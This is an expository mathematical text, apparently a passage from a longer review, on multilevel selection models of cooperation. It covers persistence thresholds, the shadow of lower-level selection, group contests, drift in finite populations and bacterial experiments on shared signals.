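∂f/∂t = ∂[x(1 − x)s(x)f]/∂x + λ[G(x) − Ḡ]f.

The first term describes selection within groups, and the second describes selection between groups. Both work as in Kimura's diffusion model, except that a group's growth depends on its average payoff instead of its share of cooperators. If s is constant and G(x) = x, the equation reduces to Kimura's without drift and migration, which is the case Luo and Mattingly studied.

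The strength of between-group selection is λ = Λ × w_G/w_I. The ratio w_G/w_I is the W from the finite model, and Λ depends on how often groups reproduce. If each member reproduces 50 times for every time its group does, Λ is 1/50, and payoffs must affect groups 50 times as strongly as individuals for λ to reach 1. The formula for rare splitting leaves out Λ because its groups become uniform, and a uniform group loses no cooperators while it waits to split. Here, mixed groups keep losing cooperators, so they lose more the longer they wait to split.

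### When cooperation persists

Without drift, mutation or migration, no group ever becomes more cooperative, so every cooperative group that exists much later descends from one that was even more cooperative at the start. The outcome therefore depends on θ, which measures how rare almost fully cooperative groups are in the starting population.

When y is small, the share of groups with less than a fraction y of defectors is proportional to y^θ, where θ is called the Hölder exponent near full cooperation. If every mix of cooperators and defectors is equally common at the start, θ is 1, and one group in 100 has fewer than 1 percent defectors. If the starting density is 2(1 − x), where x is the fraction of cooperators, θ is 2, and only one group in 10,000 has so few.

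The threshold then comes from a race between two rates. In an almost fully cooperative group of the donation game, the share of defectors grows like e^(ct). A group that is still cooperative at time t must therefore descend from one whose share of defectors was smaller by a factor of e^(−ct), and such groups made up a share of the starting population proportional to e^(−θct). Meanwhile, those groups multiply faster than defector groups by a factor of e^(λ(b − c)t). Cooperation persists if the second rate is higher:

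λ(b − c) > θc, or b/c > 1 + θ/λ.

For other games, a defector's lead in a cooperative group, s(1), takes the place of c, and the payoff gap between all-cooperator and all-defector groups takes the place of b − c. The threshold is then

λ* = θ × s(1) / [G(1) − G(0)].

For b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 2, the threshold is λ = 1. Cooperators persist forever alongside defectors when λ is above the threshold, while every group approaches full defection when λ is below it. In the donation game, θ/λ plays roughly the same role as n/m in the finite threshold.

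The average share of cooperators at the start affects neither the threshold nor the long-run outcome. Suppose λ is 4. If every group starts with between 40 and 90 percent cooperators, no group is close to full cooperation, so θ is infinite and cooperation disappears. If instead 99 percent of groups start with no cooperators and the rest are spread evenly over all compositions, θ is 1 and the population ends up 87.5 percent cooperative, as the next calculation shows. If even a small share of groups starts with no defectors, θ is 0, and those groups take over no matter how weak between-group selection is.

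The starting distribution has a permanent effect because θ never changes. Within-group selection multiplies the share of defectors by the same factor in every nearly cooperative group, and between-group selection multiplies the number of these groups by a factor that is nearly the same for all of them. Both change how common such groups are, but the fraction of groups with a defector share below y remains proportional to y^θ when y is small.

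Some starting distributions have no single θ because the share of nearly cooperative groups falls quickly over some ranges of y and slowly over others. Cooney and Mori prove that a threshold still exists and depends on the smaller of two limiting values of θ. If the two values differ and cooperation persists, the population never reaches a steady state, and even its payoff averaged over time keeps fluctuating.

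This permanent memory depends on groups that few real populations contain. With c = 1, a group with a cooperative majority after ten units of time descends from one that started with fewer than one defector per 22,000 members. With θ = 2, only one group in 485 million starts that way. A real population would probably have no such groups, or only ones with no defectors, so the model is most believable over shorter periods. Chance changes inside groups can also weaken the memory.

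### The steady state of the donation game

For the donation game, the long-run distribution of groups has a simple formula. In the steady state, the two kinds of selection cancel out at every x. Writing x̄ for the average share of cooperators and K for λ(b − c)/c, the equation becomes

d[x(1 − x)f]/dx = −K(x − x̄)f.

Dividing both sides by x(1 − x)f gives the relative slope of x(1 − x)f, which equals Kx̄/x − K(1 − x̄)/(1 − x). Integrating this gives

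f ∝ x^(Kx̄ − 1) × (1 − x)^(K(1 − x̄) − 1).

There is one such distribution for every x̄ between 0 and 1, and the starting population determines which one is reached. Near full cooperation, the share of groups with fewer than y defectors is proportional to y^(K(1 − x̄)). Since θ hasn't changed, K(1 − x̄) must equal θ, and therefore Kx̄ = K − θ. The result is a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for shares between 0 and 1, with the parameters

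λ(b − c)/c − θ and θ.

The first parameter must be positive, which gives the persistence threshold again. The average share of cooperators is 1 − θc/[λ(b − c)], or 1 − λ*/λ, and the average payoff is b − c − θc/λ. For b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 2:

| λ | Cooperators' average share | Average payoff (maximum 2) | Cooperators' share in the most common groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0% | 0 | 0% |
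| 1.5 | 33% | 0.67 | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 1.5 | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 1.8 | 94% |
| 100 | 99% | 1.98 | 99.5% |

At λ = 4, the parameters are 6 and 2, and about 94 percent of groups have a cooperative majority, up from 25 percent if the starting density was 2(1 − x). But cooperation can remain rare even above the threshold. At λ = 1.1, only 9 percent of individuals cooperate, and most of them are in a small minority of groups.

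Doubling λ or halving θ halves the distance from full cooperation, so stronger competition between groups and a better starting population can substitute for each other. In this game, strong enough competition between groups brings the population as close to full cooperation as one likes.

### The shadow of lower-level selection

This is no longer true if a mixed group does better than a fully cooperative one. Suppose a second helper partly duplicates what the first one does, so two cooperators get b − c + d each, where d is negative. With b = 3, c = 1 and d = −1.5, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but two cooperators get 0.5 each, or 1 in total, while a cooperator and a defector still get −1 and 3, or 2 in total.

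The average payoff in a group is now

G(x) = (b − c)x + dx² = 2x − 1.5x².

It is highest at x = (b − c)/(−2d), or two thirds, where members get 0.667 on average. In a fully cooperative group they get 0.5. A defector's lead over a cooperator is c − dx, so s(1) is 2.5. With θ = 2, the threshold is therefore 2 × 2.5/0.5 = 10, ten times as high as without the negative synergy. Above the threshold, the average payoff is 0.5 − 5/λ:

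| λ | Average payoff | Cooperators' share in the most common groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or less | 0 | 0% |
| 20 | 0.25 | 11% |
| 100 | 0.45 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 0.495 | 33% |
| Without limit | 0.5 | 33.3% |
| Best possible group | 0.667 | 66.7% |

Even with unlimited between-group selection, the population settles at one third cooperators, half the share that gives a group its highest payoff. A group with this mix has the same payoff as a fully cooperative group. Cooney called this shortfall the shadow of lower-level selection.

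Even when competition between groups is extremely strong, groups with two thirds cooperators don't replace all the others, because no group stays at two thirds. Defectors soon make it less cooperative, and only descendants of groups that were closer to full cooperation can take its place. Groups made up almost entirely of cooperators are the source of all other cooperative groups, and they have to keep up their own numbers.

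Within-group selection reduces the share of these nearly cooperative groups at a rate of θ × s(1), as in the race above. In a steady state, their reproduction has to make up for this loss exactly, so λ[G(1) − Ḡ] = θ × s(1), and therefore

Ḡ = G(1) − θ × s(1)/λ = (λ*/λ)G(0) + (1 − λ*/λ)G(1).

If the average payoff were higher than G(1), nearly cooperative groups would be losing ground to other groups as well as to defectors inside them. The source would dry up, and the average payoff would fall. (The 2022 preprint by Cooney and colleagues prints λ/λ* instead of λ*/λ in the first part of this formula, and omits the minus sign in the formula for the best share of cooperators.)

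A line of descendants benefits only once from passing through the best mixtures. At λ = 20, this makes it at most about 77 times as numerous as a line that stayed fully cooperative. If we trace the line back far enough, it has spent nearly all its time close to full cooperation, so its long-run growth rate depends on G(1), and the one-time gain doesn't raise it.

The population therefore falls short of the best payoff in two ways. At λ = 100, it gets 0.45 instead of the 0.5 that unlimited between-group selection would give it. This gap shrinks as λ grows, as it does in the donation game. The gap between 0.5 and the best payoff, 0.667, remains at any λ.

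In games of this kind, the limiting share of cooperators falls short of the best share by as much as the best share falls short of full cooperation. If the best share is 75 percent, the limit is 50 percent, and if it is 60 percent, the limit is 20 percent. As d approaches −2 in the example, the limit falls to zero and the threshold becomes infinite, although a half-cooperative group would still get 0.5 per member. When d is −1 or higher, full cooperation is best for the group, and there is no permanent gap.

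### How far the results have been proved

Luo and Mattingly proved that the population converges to a steady state when defectors have a constant advantage and each cooperator adds the same amount to a group's success. Cooney proved convergence for special cases of the prisoner's dilemma in which the change inside each group can be solved exactly. *Analysis of Multilevel Replicator Dynamics for General Two-Strategy Social Dilemmas* (2019) extended the model to other two-strategy games, but convergence for the general prisoner's dilemma remained a conjecture.

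Cooney and Mori proved that if the starting population has a single, positive and finite θ and λ is above the threshold, the population converges to the steady state with the same θ. Their proof covers any smooth payoff functions, not only those from games, for which defectors always do better than cooperators within a group and fully cooperative groups do better than groups of defectors. They also proved that for every starting distribution in which the limiting values of θ are positive, the population's long-time average payoff cannot exceed that of a fully cooperative group. As λ grows without limit, the steady states concentrate on groups with exactly that payoff.

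The assumption that defectors always do better than cooperators within a group is necessary. In a hawk–dove game, for example, each type does better when it is rare, so every group approaches a stable mix of the two, and cooperation survives without any competition between groups. To raise cooperation above its level in that mix, fully cooperative groups have to outcompete mixed groups instead of groups of defectors. Mixed groups already do fairly well, so the payoff gap is smaller, and between-group selection has to be stronger than a comparison with defector groups would suggest.

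### Contests between pairs of groups

So far, a group's rate of reproduction has depended only on its own payoff. In a war or a contest for territory, it also depends on the opponent. Alexiou and Cooney (2025), in *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection*, therefore let randomly chosen groups meet in pairs. A group with a share x of cooperators defeats one with a share y with probability ρ(x, y), and a copy of the winner replaces the loser. The second term of the equation becomes

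λ × [2 × (average probability of winning) − 1] × f,

where the average is over all possible opponents. Here λ is Λ/w_I and measures only how often groups meet, compared with the strength of selection inside them. How much payoffs affect the outcome is part of ρ.

Under some rules for deciding which group wins a contest, all of Cooney and Mori's results still apply. Robert Boyd and colleagues, for example, had assumed that the gap between two groups' chances of winning is proportional to the difference in their shares of cooperators, so that a group with 80 percent cooperators beats one with 30 percent three times out of four. Contests under this rule have the same effect as independent reproduction with G(x) = x.

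The rules are harder to analyze when a payoff difference has less additional effect as it grows. In one of Alexiou and Cooney's rules, the probability of winning follows an S-shaped curve and levels off near 1. A group's success then depends on the whole distribution of opponents, and the earlier proofs no longer work. Alexiou and Cooney prove that the equation has exactly one solution for each starting population, that the limiting values of θ still never change, and that defectors take over if λ is low enough. They have not proved that the population converges to a steady state at higher λ. The threshold and the shadow are conjectures based on conditions that any steady state would have to meet, and Alexiou and Cooney's numerical solutions agree with these conjectures.

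The race between the two rates suggests what the threshold should be. In a population of defector groups, nearly cooperative groups multiply at a rate of λ[2ρ(1, 0) − 1], so cooperation should persist if

λ > θ × s(1) / [2ρ(1, 0) − 1].

With c = 1 and θ = 2, λ would have to exceed 2.5 if cooperative groups beat defector groups nine times out of ten, and 2 even if they always won. Because the chance of winning can't exceed 1, raising b can't make up for contests that are too rare. If groups reproduce independently instead, a large enough b can compensate for any positive λ.

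The balance that explained the ceiling also suggests that a fully cooperative group would beat a steady-state population with an average probability of 1/2 + θ × s(1)/(2λ), which is 75 percent at λ = 4 in the example. As λ grows, this probability falls towards one half but not below it. On average, the population would at best match a fully cooperative group, even if a mixed group could beat a fully cooperative one.

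In a stag hunt, cooperators do better than defectors once enough of their group cooperates. Alexiou and Cooney show, without relying on the conjectures, that any amount of competition between groups leads to full cooperation in this game, provided the most cooperative groups have the advantage in contests.

### Mechanisms inside groups

Between-group selection can be weaker if something inside the groups reduces a defector's lead. Suppose individuals meet their own type with probability r and a random member of the group otherwise. A defector in a cooperative group then receives help only with probability 1 − r, so its lead falls from c to c − rb. A fully cooperative group still gets b − c. Inserting this in the race gives

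b/c > 1 + (1 − r)θ/(λ + rθ).

Two kinds of reciprocity lead to the same formula. In indirect reciprocity, cooperators recognise a defector by its reputation with probability r and refuse to help. In direct reciprocity, a pair plays another round with probability r, and cooperators stop helping a partner that has defected. (Cooney and colleagues' preprint contains two lists of these thresholds, which disagree on assortment and on direct reciprocity, but the calculation is the same for both.)

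With r = 0.25, θ = 2 and λ = 1, cooperation is possible when the benefit is more than twice the cost. Assortment alone would require a benefit of more than four times the cost, and between-group selection alone would require more than three times. Together, they therefore make cooperation possible in some games where either alone would fail.

If individuals instead value their partner's payoff F times as much as their own, a defector's lead is (c − Fb)/(1 + F), and the threshold is somewhat lower still.

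Networks are less reliable. Suppose each member interacts only with k neighbours. The effect depends on how individuals replace one another. Birth–death updating, the rule described earlier in which offspring replace a random neighbour, always makes cooperation harder. Under death–birth updating, a random individual dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place, which can help or hurt. Under imitation, a random individual compares its own payoff with its neighbours' and may copy one of them. For θ = 2, the thresholds for b/c are:

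| Mechanism | A single large group | Many groups, λ = 1 | Many groups, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 3 | 1.5 |
| Assortment or reciprocity, r = 0.25 | 4 | 2 | 1.33 |
| Concern for the partner, F = 0.25 | 4 | 1.86 | 1.27 |
| Three neighbours, death–birth | 3 | 2.2 | 1.55 |
| Three neighbours, imitation | 5 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Three neighbours, birth–death | none | 7 | 2.5 |

In a single group with death–birth updating, having fewer neighbours always helps cooperation, because cooperation needs b/c to exceed k. With many groups, having three neighbours helps cooperation at λ = 1 but slightly hinders it at λ = 4, because cooperators and defectors compete directly with their neighbours, which increases a defector's lead when the benefit is small. With death–birth updating, a network reduces a defector's lead in a cooperative group only if b/c exceeds 1 + 2/k. When between-group selection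 is strong, cooperation can persist at lower ratios, where the network hinders it.

The threshold with death–birth updating is

b/c > 1 + k(k − 1)θ/[(k + 1)(k − 2)λ + kθ],

which is below 1 + θ/λ only if k is larger than 2λ/θ. With imitation, k must be larger than 6λ/θ. In both cases, an intermediate number of neighbours may be best. At λ = 4 and θ = 2, the threshold for death–birth updating is lowest with seven or eight neighbours, but at 1.483 it is barely below the 1.5 of a well-mixed group. The network formulas are also less certain than the others. They rely on an approximation that tracks only pairs of neighbours and assumes weak selection, and Cooney and colleagues note that a rigorous derivation with two levels of selection may need more care.

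None of these mechanisms raises the payoff of a fully cooperative group, so they can't raise the ceiling on payoff, but they can change how much cooperation the population reaches. In the game with d = −1.5, a network with three neighbours puts more cooperators next to each other, which leaves fewer of the mixed pairs that made mixed groups successful. The share of cooperators that gives the best payoff rises from 67 to 83 percent, and the share reached in the limit of strong between-group selection rises from 33 to 67 percent. The payoff in that limit is still 0.5. The permanent gap between it and the best possible payoff nearly closes because the best possible payoff falls from 0.667 to 0.521.

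### How much effort cooperators should make

Cooperators can also differ in how much they give. More generous cooperators make their group more successful, but they are more profitable to exploit. Cooney and colleagues examine this in a game where an individual making effort e gets a payoff of ẽ(a − e) when its partner makes effort ẽ. With a = 10, a group whose members all make the same effort does best when that effort is 5, which gives each member a payoff of 25.

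Suppose defectors make an effort of 1, so that a group of defectors gets 9 per member, and θ is 2. The long-run average payoff then depends on the cooperators' effort as follows:

| λ | Payoff if cooperators' effort is 5 | Effort with the highest payoff | Payoff at that effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 2.75 | 15.1 |
| 8 | 20 | 4.1 | 21.0 |
| 20 | 23 | 4.6 | 23.2 |

At λ = 2, cooperators disappear if they make the ideal effort, because their threshold is then 2.5, but persist if they make little more than half that effort. Cooney and colleagues call the effort with the highest long-run payoff the second-best solution. It is always below the ideal effort, but approaches it as between-group selection strengthens.

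Competition between groups could also select this effort level. Cooney and Mori consider populations in which several types of groups, each type with its own game, compete for the same places. They prove that the type with the highest long-run growth rate takes over. If θ is the same for every type, this is the type with the highest long-run average payoff. At λ = 2, groups whose cooperators make an effort of 2.75 would therefore displace groups whose cooperators make an effort of 5, even though a fully cooperative group of the second type would do better than any group of the first.

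## Judging how far chance decides when groups are few

In the continuum model, the same starting population always leads to the same outcome. With only five groups, one run may end with all cooperators and the next with all defectors, because drift affects both individuals and groups. Drift within small groups can help cooperation by removing all the defectors from some of them, which leaves the fully cooperative groups that between-group selection depends on. But when there are few groups, drift also largely determines which of them survive, so cooperative groups may gain little from their higher rate of reproduction.

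### Drift inside groups

Suppose half the members of a group cooperate and defectors reproduce 10 percent faster. Without drift, defectors would always take over. In the Moran process, cooperators in a group of n take over with probability 1/(1 + 1.1^(n/2)), which is 38 percent in a group of ten, 0.8 percent in a group of 100, and about one in 500 quintillion in a group of 1,000.

Whether a population gets any fully cooperative groups therefore depends on n and m. Suppose all groups start half cooperative and become uniform before any of them reproduces. With five groups of ten, the probability that at least one becomes fully cooperative is 91 percent. With ten groups of 100, it is only 8 percent, and raising it to 99 percent takes about 500 such groups.

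*Two level natural selection with a quasi-stationarity approach* (Velleret, 2020) shows how strongly between-group selection depends on this randomness. It starts from a second version of the continuum model, in which Luo and Mattingly kept the drift. They let n and m grow without limit, but made births more frequent in proportion to n and group replacements more frequent in proportion to m, while holding the total effect of selection constant. Random changes then don't average out at either level.

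Velleret keeps the drift inside groups and drops the drift among them, which is reasonable if there are far more groups than members per group. The share x of cooperators in a group then changes according to

dx = −s·x(1 − x)dt + √(2δx(1 − x)) dB,

where s is the defectors' advantage, dB is random noise and δ, the strength of drift, is proportional to 1/n. If fully cooperative groups reproduce fastest, they eventually take over in this model, however large s is. Without drift, a population in which every group starts half cooperative would lose all its cooperators. With drift, some fraction of the groups becomes fully cooperative. Even if that fraction is one in a trillion, an infinite population contains infinitely many such groups, and they outbreed the rest.

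In a real population of m groups, the smallest nonzero fraction of groups is one out of m. Velleret therefore repeated the numerical calculations with a cutoff, setting any fraction of groups below it to zero. When drift inside groups was weak, this could delay or prevent the success of cooperation, even with a cutoff as low as 10⁻²⁰. When drift was stronger, the cutoff mattered much less. Velleret warns that the test depends on how finely the calculation divides time and the range of x, and leaves simulations of finite populations for later work.

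Drift can also favour cooperators if they keep their group larger. *Demographic noise can reverse the direction of deterministic selection* (Constable, Rogers and colleagues, 2016) models a population of variable size in which cooperators release a substance that helps everyone reproduce. If producing the substance doesn't reduce a cooperator's own reproduction, a lone mutant's chance of taking over is one divided by the size of the population it enters. Suppose defectors maintain a population of 100 and cooperators one of 200. A lone cooperator then has a 1 percent chance of taking over from defectors, while a lone defector has a 0.5 percent chance of taking over from cooperators. If producing the substance does reduce the cooperator's reproduction, but by a small enough amount, this difference shrinks without reversing. Models that give every group the same n leave out this effect.

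### Drift among groups

Now suppose every group is already uniform, 40 percent of the groups are cooperative, and these reproduce 10 percent faster than the others. Each new group replaces a random one. If i of the m groups are cooperative at the start, the probability that they take over is

(1 + γ + … + γ^(i−1)) / (1 + γ + … + γ^(m−1)) = (1 − γ^i) / (1 − γ^m),

where γ is the fitness of a defector group divided by that of a cooperative group, here 1/1.1. With two cooperative groups out of five, this is (1 − 0.826)/(1 − 0.621), or 46 percent. With 40 out of 100, it is 98 percent. Chance alone would give 40 percent in both cases.

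| Number of groups, m | Cooperative at the start | Takeover with a 10% advantage | Takeover with a 1% advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 46% | 41% |
| 10 | 4 | 52% | 41% |
| 20 | 8 | 63% | 42% |
| 50 | 20 | 86% | 46% |
| 100 | 40 | 98% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 400 | practically 100% | 98% |

Five groups with a 10 percent advantage have the same chance as 50 groups with a 1 percent advantage, and 100 groups with the larger advantage match 1,000 with the smaller one. To see why, write g for the advantage and p for the share of groups that are cooperative at the start. If g is small, γ^m is about e^(−gm), so the probability becomes

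(1 − e^(−gmp)) / (1 − e^(−gm)).

For a given start, only the product of g and m matters. If gm is well below 1, the formula is close to p + p(1 − p)gm/2, the result of pure chance plus a small correction. For the five groups, gm is 0.5 and the correction is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5/2 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points. If gm is large, the probability of failure is about e^(−gmp), which shrinks quickly as gm grows. As a rule of thumb, selection between groups decides the outcome reliably only if the advantage times the number of groups is well above 1.

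The rule also follows from comparing speeds. If one round consists of m group replacements, selection takes roughly 1/g rounds to change the mix of groups substantially, while drift takes roughly m rounds. When 1/g is larger than m, drift usually eliminates one type before selection has had much effect. The same boundary applies to populations of individuals. According to *Logarithmic scaling of selective sweep curves* (2026), "weak selection" commonly means an advantage of the order of 1/N in a population of N.

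The product gm has to be further above 1 when fewer of the groups are cooperative at the start. If 40 percent are, a 95 percent chance of cooperation taking over requires a gm of about 7.5, which means about 80 groups if cooperative groups reproduce 10 percent faster than the others. With only five groups, the two cooperative ones would have to reproduce about 4.5 times as fast as the other three.

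A single cooperative group is unlikely to take over, even when there are many groups. With a 10 percent advantage, it has a 24 percent chance of replacing four defector groups but only a 9 percent chance of replacing 99, because it will probably disappear before it has made many copies of itself.

Having more groups mainly protects cooperation that is already common. A lone defector group has a 16 percent chance of replacing four cooperative groups, but only a seven in a million chance of replacing 99. Velleret compares this to a ratchet because, when there are many groups and selection inside them is weak, cooperation occasionally spreads but is hardly ever lost again.

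### Drift at both levels

Dawson (2018), in *Multilevel mutation-selection systems and set-valued duals*, examines the effects of drift at one level, at both or at neither. Without any drift, cooperation survives only if some groups are almost fully cooperative at the start, as in the continuum model. With drift inside groups but not among them, this requirement disappears. Whatever the migration rate, cooperators then take over from any mixed start if between-group selection is strong enough.

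Cooperators always disappear when there is some migration and drift occurs among groups but not inside them. Random replacement and migration make the groups more and more alike, and nothing inside them creates new differences. Eventually the groups differ too little for selection between them to matter, and only the defectors' advantage remains. If drift occurs at both levels and there is no mutation, one type eventually takes over, but it can be either one, so a calculation can only give the probability of each outcome.

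If selection is weak and groups become uniform before they reproduce, this probability has a simple form. By Velleret's calculation, a lone cooperator takes over the whole population with a probability of about

(1/nm) × [1 + (mg − ns)/2],

where s is now the proportion by which defectors reproduce faster inside a group. When n and m are large, this matches the earlier formula for rare splitting. Whether cooperators do better than a neutral type depends only on the ratio of mg to ns, but the size of each shows how much is left to chance:

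| | mg well below 1 | mg well above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **ns well below 1** | Mostly chance decides. | Cooperation spreads more often than by chance and is rarely lost. |
| **ns well above 1** | Defection spreads more often than by chance and is rarely lost. | Whichever type is established usually stays. |

The last case is closer to a deadlock between the two levels than to a balance. A lone cooperator almost never takes over its own group, and a group of defectors almost never displaces the cooperative groups. Velleret concludes that in very large populations, strong effects in opposite directions at the two levels tend to preserve whatever already exists. Change then comes mostly from mutations with small effects.

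### When passing the threshold changes little

Five groups of ten with b = 5 and c = 1 pass the threshold, which is 4.33. Suppose fitness is e^(w × payoff), the exponential form introduced earlier for strong selection, with w = 0.1. The probabilities are then:

| | Lone cooperator | Lone defector |
|---|---|---|
| Takes over its own group | 4.5% | 18.3% |
| Its group then takes over the population | 38.1% | 7.7% |
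| Both | 1.7% | 1.4% |

If mutations are rare and equally common in both directions, a population of defectors produces an average of about 58 cooperative mutants before one takes over, while a population of cooperators produces about 71 defectors. The population therefore spends 71/(71 + 58), or about 55 percent, of its time in the cooperative state. But a mutant of either type is less likely to take over than a neutral mutant, which has a 2 percent chance, so cooperation passes the test that compares the two types but fails the test against chance.

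For any n and m, the share of time that the population spends in the cooperative state is 1/(1 + e^(−E)), with

E = w(m − 2)c × (b/c − threshold).

The amount by which b/c exceeds the threshold therefore has a larger effect when there are more groups. For groups of ten with b/c = 5 and w = 0.1:

| Number of groups | Threshold | Time in the cooperative state |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 45% |
| 5 | 4.33 | 55% |
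| 6 | 3.5 | 65% |
| 10 | 2.25 | 90% |
| 20 | 1.56 | 99.8% |

Four groups are below the threshold and five are above it, but the share of time they spend in the cooperative state differs by only ten percentage points. Other influences can easily outweigh that difference. If mutations from cooperation to defection are twice as common as the reverse, the share for five groups falls from 55 to 38 percent. If payoffs instead affect groups three times as strongly as individuals, which Cooney and colleagues express as W = 3, it rises from 55 to 97 percent.

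Using the exponential form of fitness makes little difference in this example. With the linear form, 1 − w + w × payoff, the population would be cooperative 54 percent of the time. But at w = 0.5, the exponential form gives 73 percent and the linear form gives zero, because a lone cooperator has a payoff of −1, so its linear fitness is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and it never reproduces. *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* shows that, in finite populations, results for weak selection don't generally carry over to stronger selection. So when payoffs strongly affect fitness, more than one rule for turning them into fitness is worth checking.

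### Why the steady state is only temporary

Cooperators and defectors can coexist forever in the continuum model, but not in a finite population without mutation. Velleret proves that, if groups copy themselves exactly and exchange no migrants, the probability that both types are still present eventually falls exponentially with time. The rate depends strongly on n and m, so a mixture may still last a long time. Velleret expects much the same behavior in the version of the model where Luo and Mattingly kept the drift.

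A population can lose its most cooperative group by chance. If a single group is more cooperative than all the others and reproduces 10 percent faster, its line has about a 91 percent chance of dying out in a large population. Only mutation or some other source of new variation can then restore that level of cooperation.

Even without such accidents, a limited number of very large groups can't maintain the steady state, and cooperation can decline quickly. In the donation game with b = 3, c = 1, θ = 2 and λ = 4, the continuum model predicts that 75 percent of individuals will cooperate in the long run. If 100 groups start with compositions drawn at random from this steady state, the most cooperative one typically has about 2 percent defectors. After four units of time, half of its members will be defectors. Starting with 10,000 groups instead of 100 would delay the decline by only 2.3 units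 of time.

Drift within smaller groups can restore fully cooperative groups that the population has lost. In a group of 100 with two defectors, there is an 83 percent chance that both defectors' lines die out, even if defectors reproduce 10 percent faster. The group then stays fully cooperative until a defector arrives or arises by mutation. In a group of a million, 2 percent would be 20,000 defectors, and chance would practically never remove them all.

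The same randomness can remove the continuum model's ceiling on payoff in games where a mixed group does best. Drift inside groups gives some mixed groups more cooperators by chance, so groups near the best mixture can maintain their numbers without constant replacement from fully cooperative ones. Velleret proves that, with infinitely many groups, a mixed population is stable if between-group selection favours mixed groups strongly enough. These results imply that groups in this population do better on average than a fully cooperative group would. The ceiling, known as the shadow of lower-level selection, therefore depends on the assumption that groups are so large that drift inside them is negligible.

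This advantage probably disappears as groups grow. Velleret conjectures that, at any fixed strength of selection, mixed groups can no longer maintain themselves once drift is weak enough. Velleret also expects, without proof, that a stable mixture will last a very long time when the number of groups is large but finite.

### Simulations of temporary groups

In *Solving the prisoner's dilemma trap in Hamilton's model*, Fontanari and Santos (2024) simulated how the outcome depends on the number of groups when groups form at random and last one generation. Each cooperator loses c, and the other members of its group share a benefit of b. More successful groups leave more offspring in the common pool from which the next groups form.

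If each offspring has one parent, cooperators always lose in this model, as in the earlier example of groups that form at random. Fontanari and Santos found that cooperators can win if each offspring must have two different parents from the same group and is equally likely to inherit either one's behaviour, but only when b/c is very high. With two parents, a lone defector among cooperators has to mate with a cooperator, which limits how much it gains from its higher fitness.

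The simulations used c = 1, the highest cost in the model, at which a lone cooperator in a group of defectors leaves no offspring. For groups of four, cooperation and defection can each resist rare invaders once b/c is above about 10.3, so the outcome depends on how many cooperators there are at the start. In an infinite population that starts with half its members cooperating, cooperators take over if b/c is above 20.37.

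Fontanari and Santos ran the model 10,000 times for each setting, with 400, 800, 1,600 or 3,200 groups, and assigned each individual's starting behaviour at random. Close to the threshold, either type could win from the same settings. Further away, the outcome was increasingly predictable, and more so when there were more groups. From 800 groups upwards, the cooperators' probability of taking over depended almost entirely on

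(b/c − 20.37) × √m.

Quadrupling the number of groups therefore halves the range of b/c in which chance plays a large part. For example, a ratio 2 above the threshold with 800 groups gives about the same probability as a ratio 1 above it with 3,200 groups.

With lasting, uniform groups, the advantage that cooperative groups need shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of groups, but here the range of uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m. The likely reason is that selection here pushes the population away from a tipping point instead of always in the same direction. An early accident can move the population across that point, and selection then pushes it further that way. Assigning behaviour at random typically moves the starting share of cooperators about 1.3 percentage points away from one half with 400 groups of four, and 0.4 points with 3,200 groups.

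Larger groups made cooperation harder and less predictable. The threshold for a population that started half cooperative rose from 9.62 in groups of three to 51.83 in groups of six. With 400 groups, the range of b/c in which either type could win also widened as group size increased.

All these populations had at least 400 groups, and the √m rule describes large numbers of groups, so it may not hold for five or ten. With five groups of four, random assignment alone would typically move the starting share by 11 percentage points, so repeated runs with the same b/c would often start on different sides of the tipping point.

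## Estimating the quantities in real populations

To apply the threshold to a real population, researchers have to count its groups and their members, and measure b, c and how often one group replaces another. With bacteria, they can choose the number of groups and founders. For human societies, they have to estimate the quantities from skeletons, genes, surveys and old field reports, and usually have to assume a value for at least one.

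### Bacteria that share a signal

*Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System* (Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler, 2009) describes an experiment with two engineered strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Both strains carry an antibiotic resistance gene that needs a signal molecule to switch it on, but only one strain, the producers, makes that molecule. The molecule passes easily through cell membranes, so nonproducers in the same culture become resistant too, without the loss of fitness that comes from making it. Producers also make a green fluorescent protein, which makes them easy to count but probably lowers their fitness further.

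The researchers prepared cultures with 12 different shares of producers, from none to all, and grew them in the antibiotic for 12 to 13 hours. In 21 repeats, nonproducers grew faster than producers in every mixed culture. But cultures that started with a higher share of producers ended up larger (correlation 0.988). When the researchers pooled the ten mixed cultures, the producers' share of the total rose by 10.5 percentage points on average.

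The strength of between-group selection depended partly on when the researchers ended the growth phase. If the cultures had grown until they stopped by themselves, one with 20 percent producers would have ended up about as large as one with 80 percent, and the producers' overall gain would have disappeared.

To separate the two levels of selection in data like these, Chuang uses an equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970. If all groups start at the same size,

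average growth × change in the overall share = covariance of growth and starting share + average of (growth × change inside the group).

The covariance measures between-group selection, and the last term measures within-group selection. Suppose three groups start with 75, 50 and 25 percent producers and grow by factors of 4.5, 3 and 1.5, while the share of producers in each falls by 5 percentage points. The covariance is 0.25 and the last term is −0.15. Dividing their sum, 0.10, by the average growth factor of 3 shows that the overall share of producers rises by 3.3 percentage points. This calculation needs neither b nor c, but it only describes a round that has already happened. Predicting the next round requires knowing how much the new groups will differ in their share of producers.

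### Founding size and maximum size

The researchers chose the mixtures by hand in the first experiment but left them to chance in the second. They diluted a half-and-half mixture so strongly that each of 288 small wells received only a small number of cells. They let these cells multiply without the antibiotic, then added it. They estimated the average number of founding cells per well from the number of wells in which nothing grew. They tried averages from 2.4 to 200, and the producers' overall share rose only when the average was small enough.

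Relatedness explains why. If all founders multiply equally before the antibiotic is added, two random cells from a well with three founders share a founder with a probability of about one third. Averaging this probability over all the wells that received any cells gives the relatedness, r, and in a donation game b/c would have to exceed 1/r:

| Average founders per well | Relatedness | b/c needed |
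|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.51 | 1.9 |
| 4.8 | 0.27 | 3.7 |
| 9.6 | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 19.2 | 0.055 | 18 |
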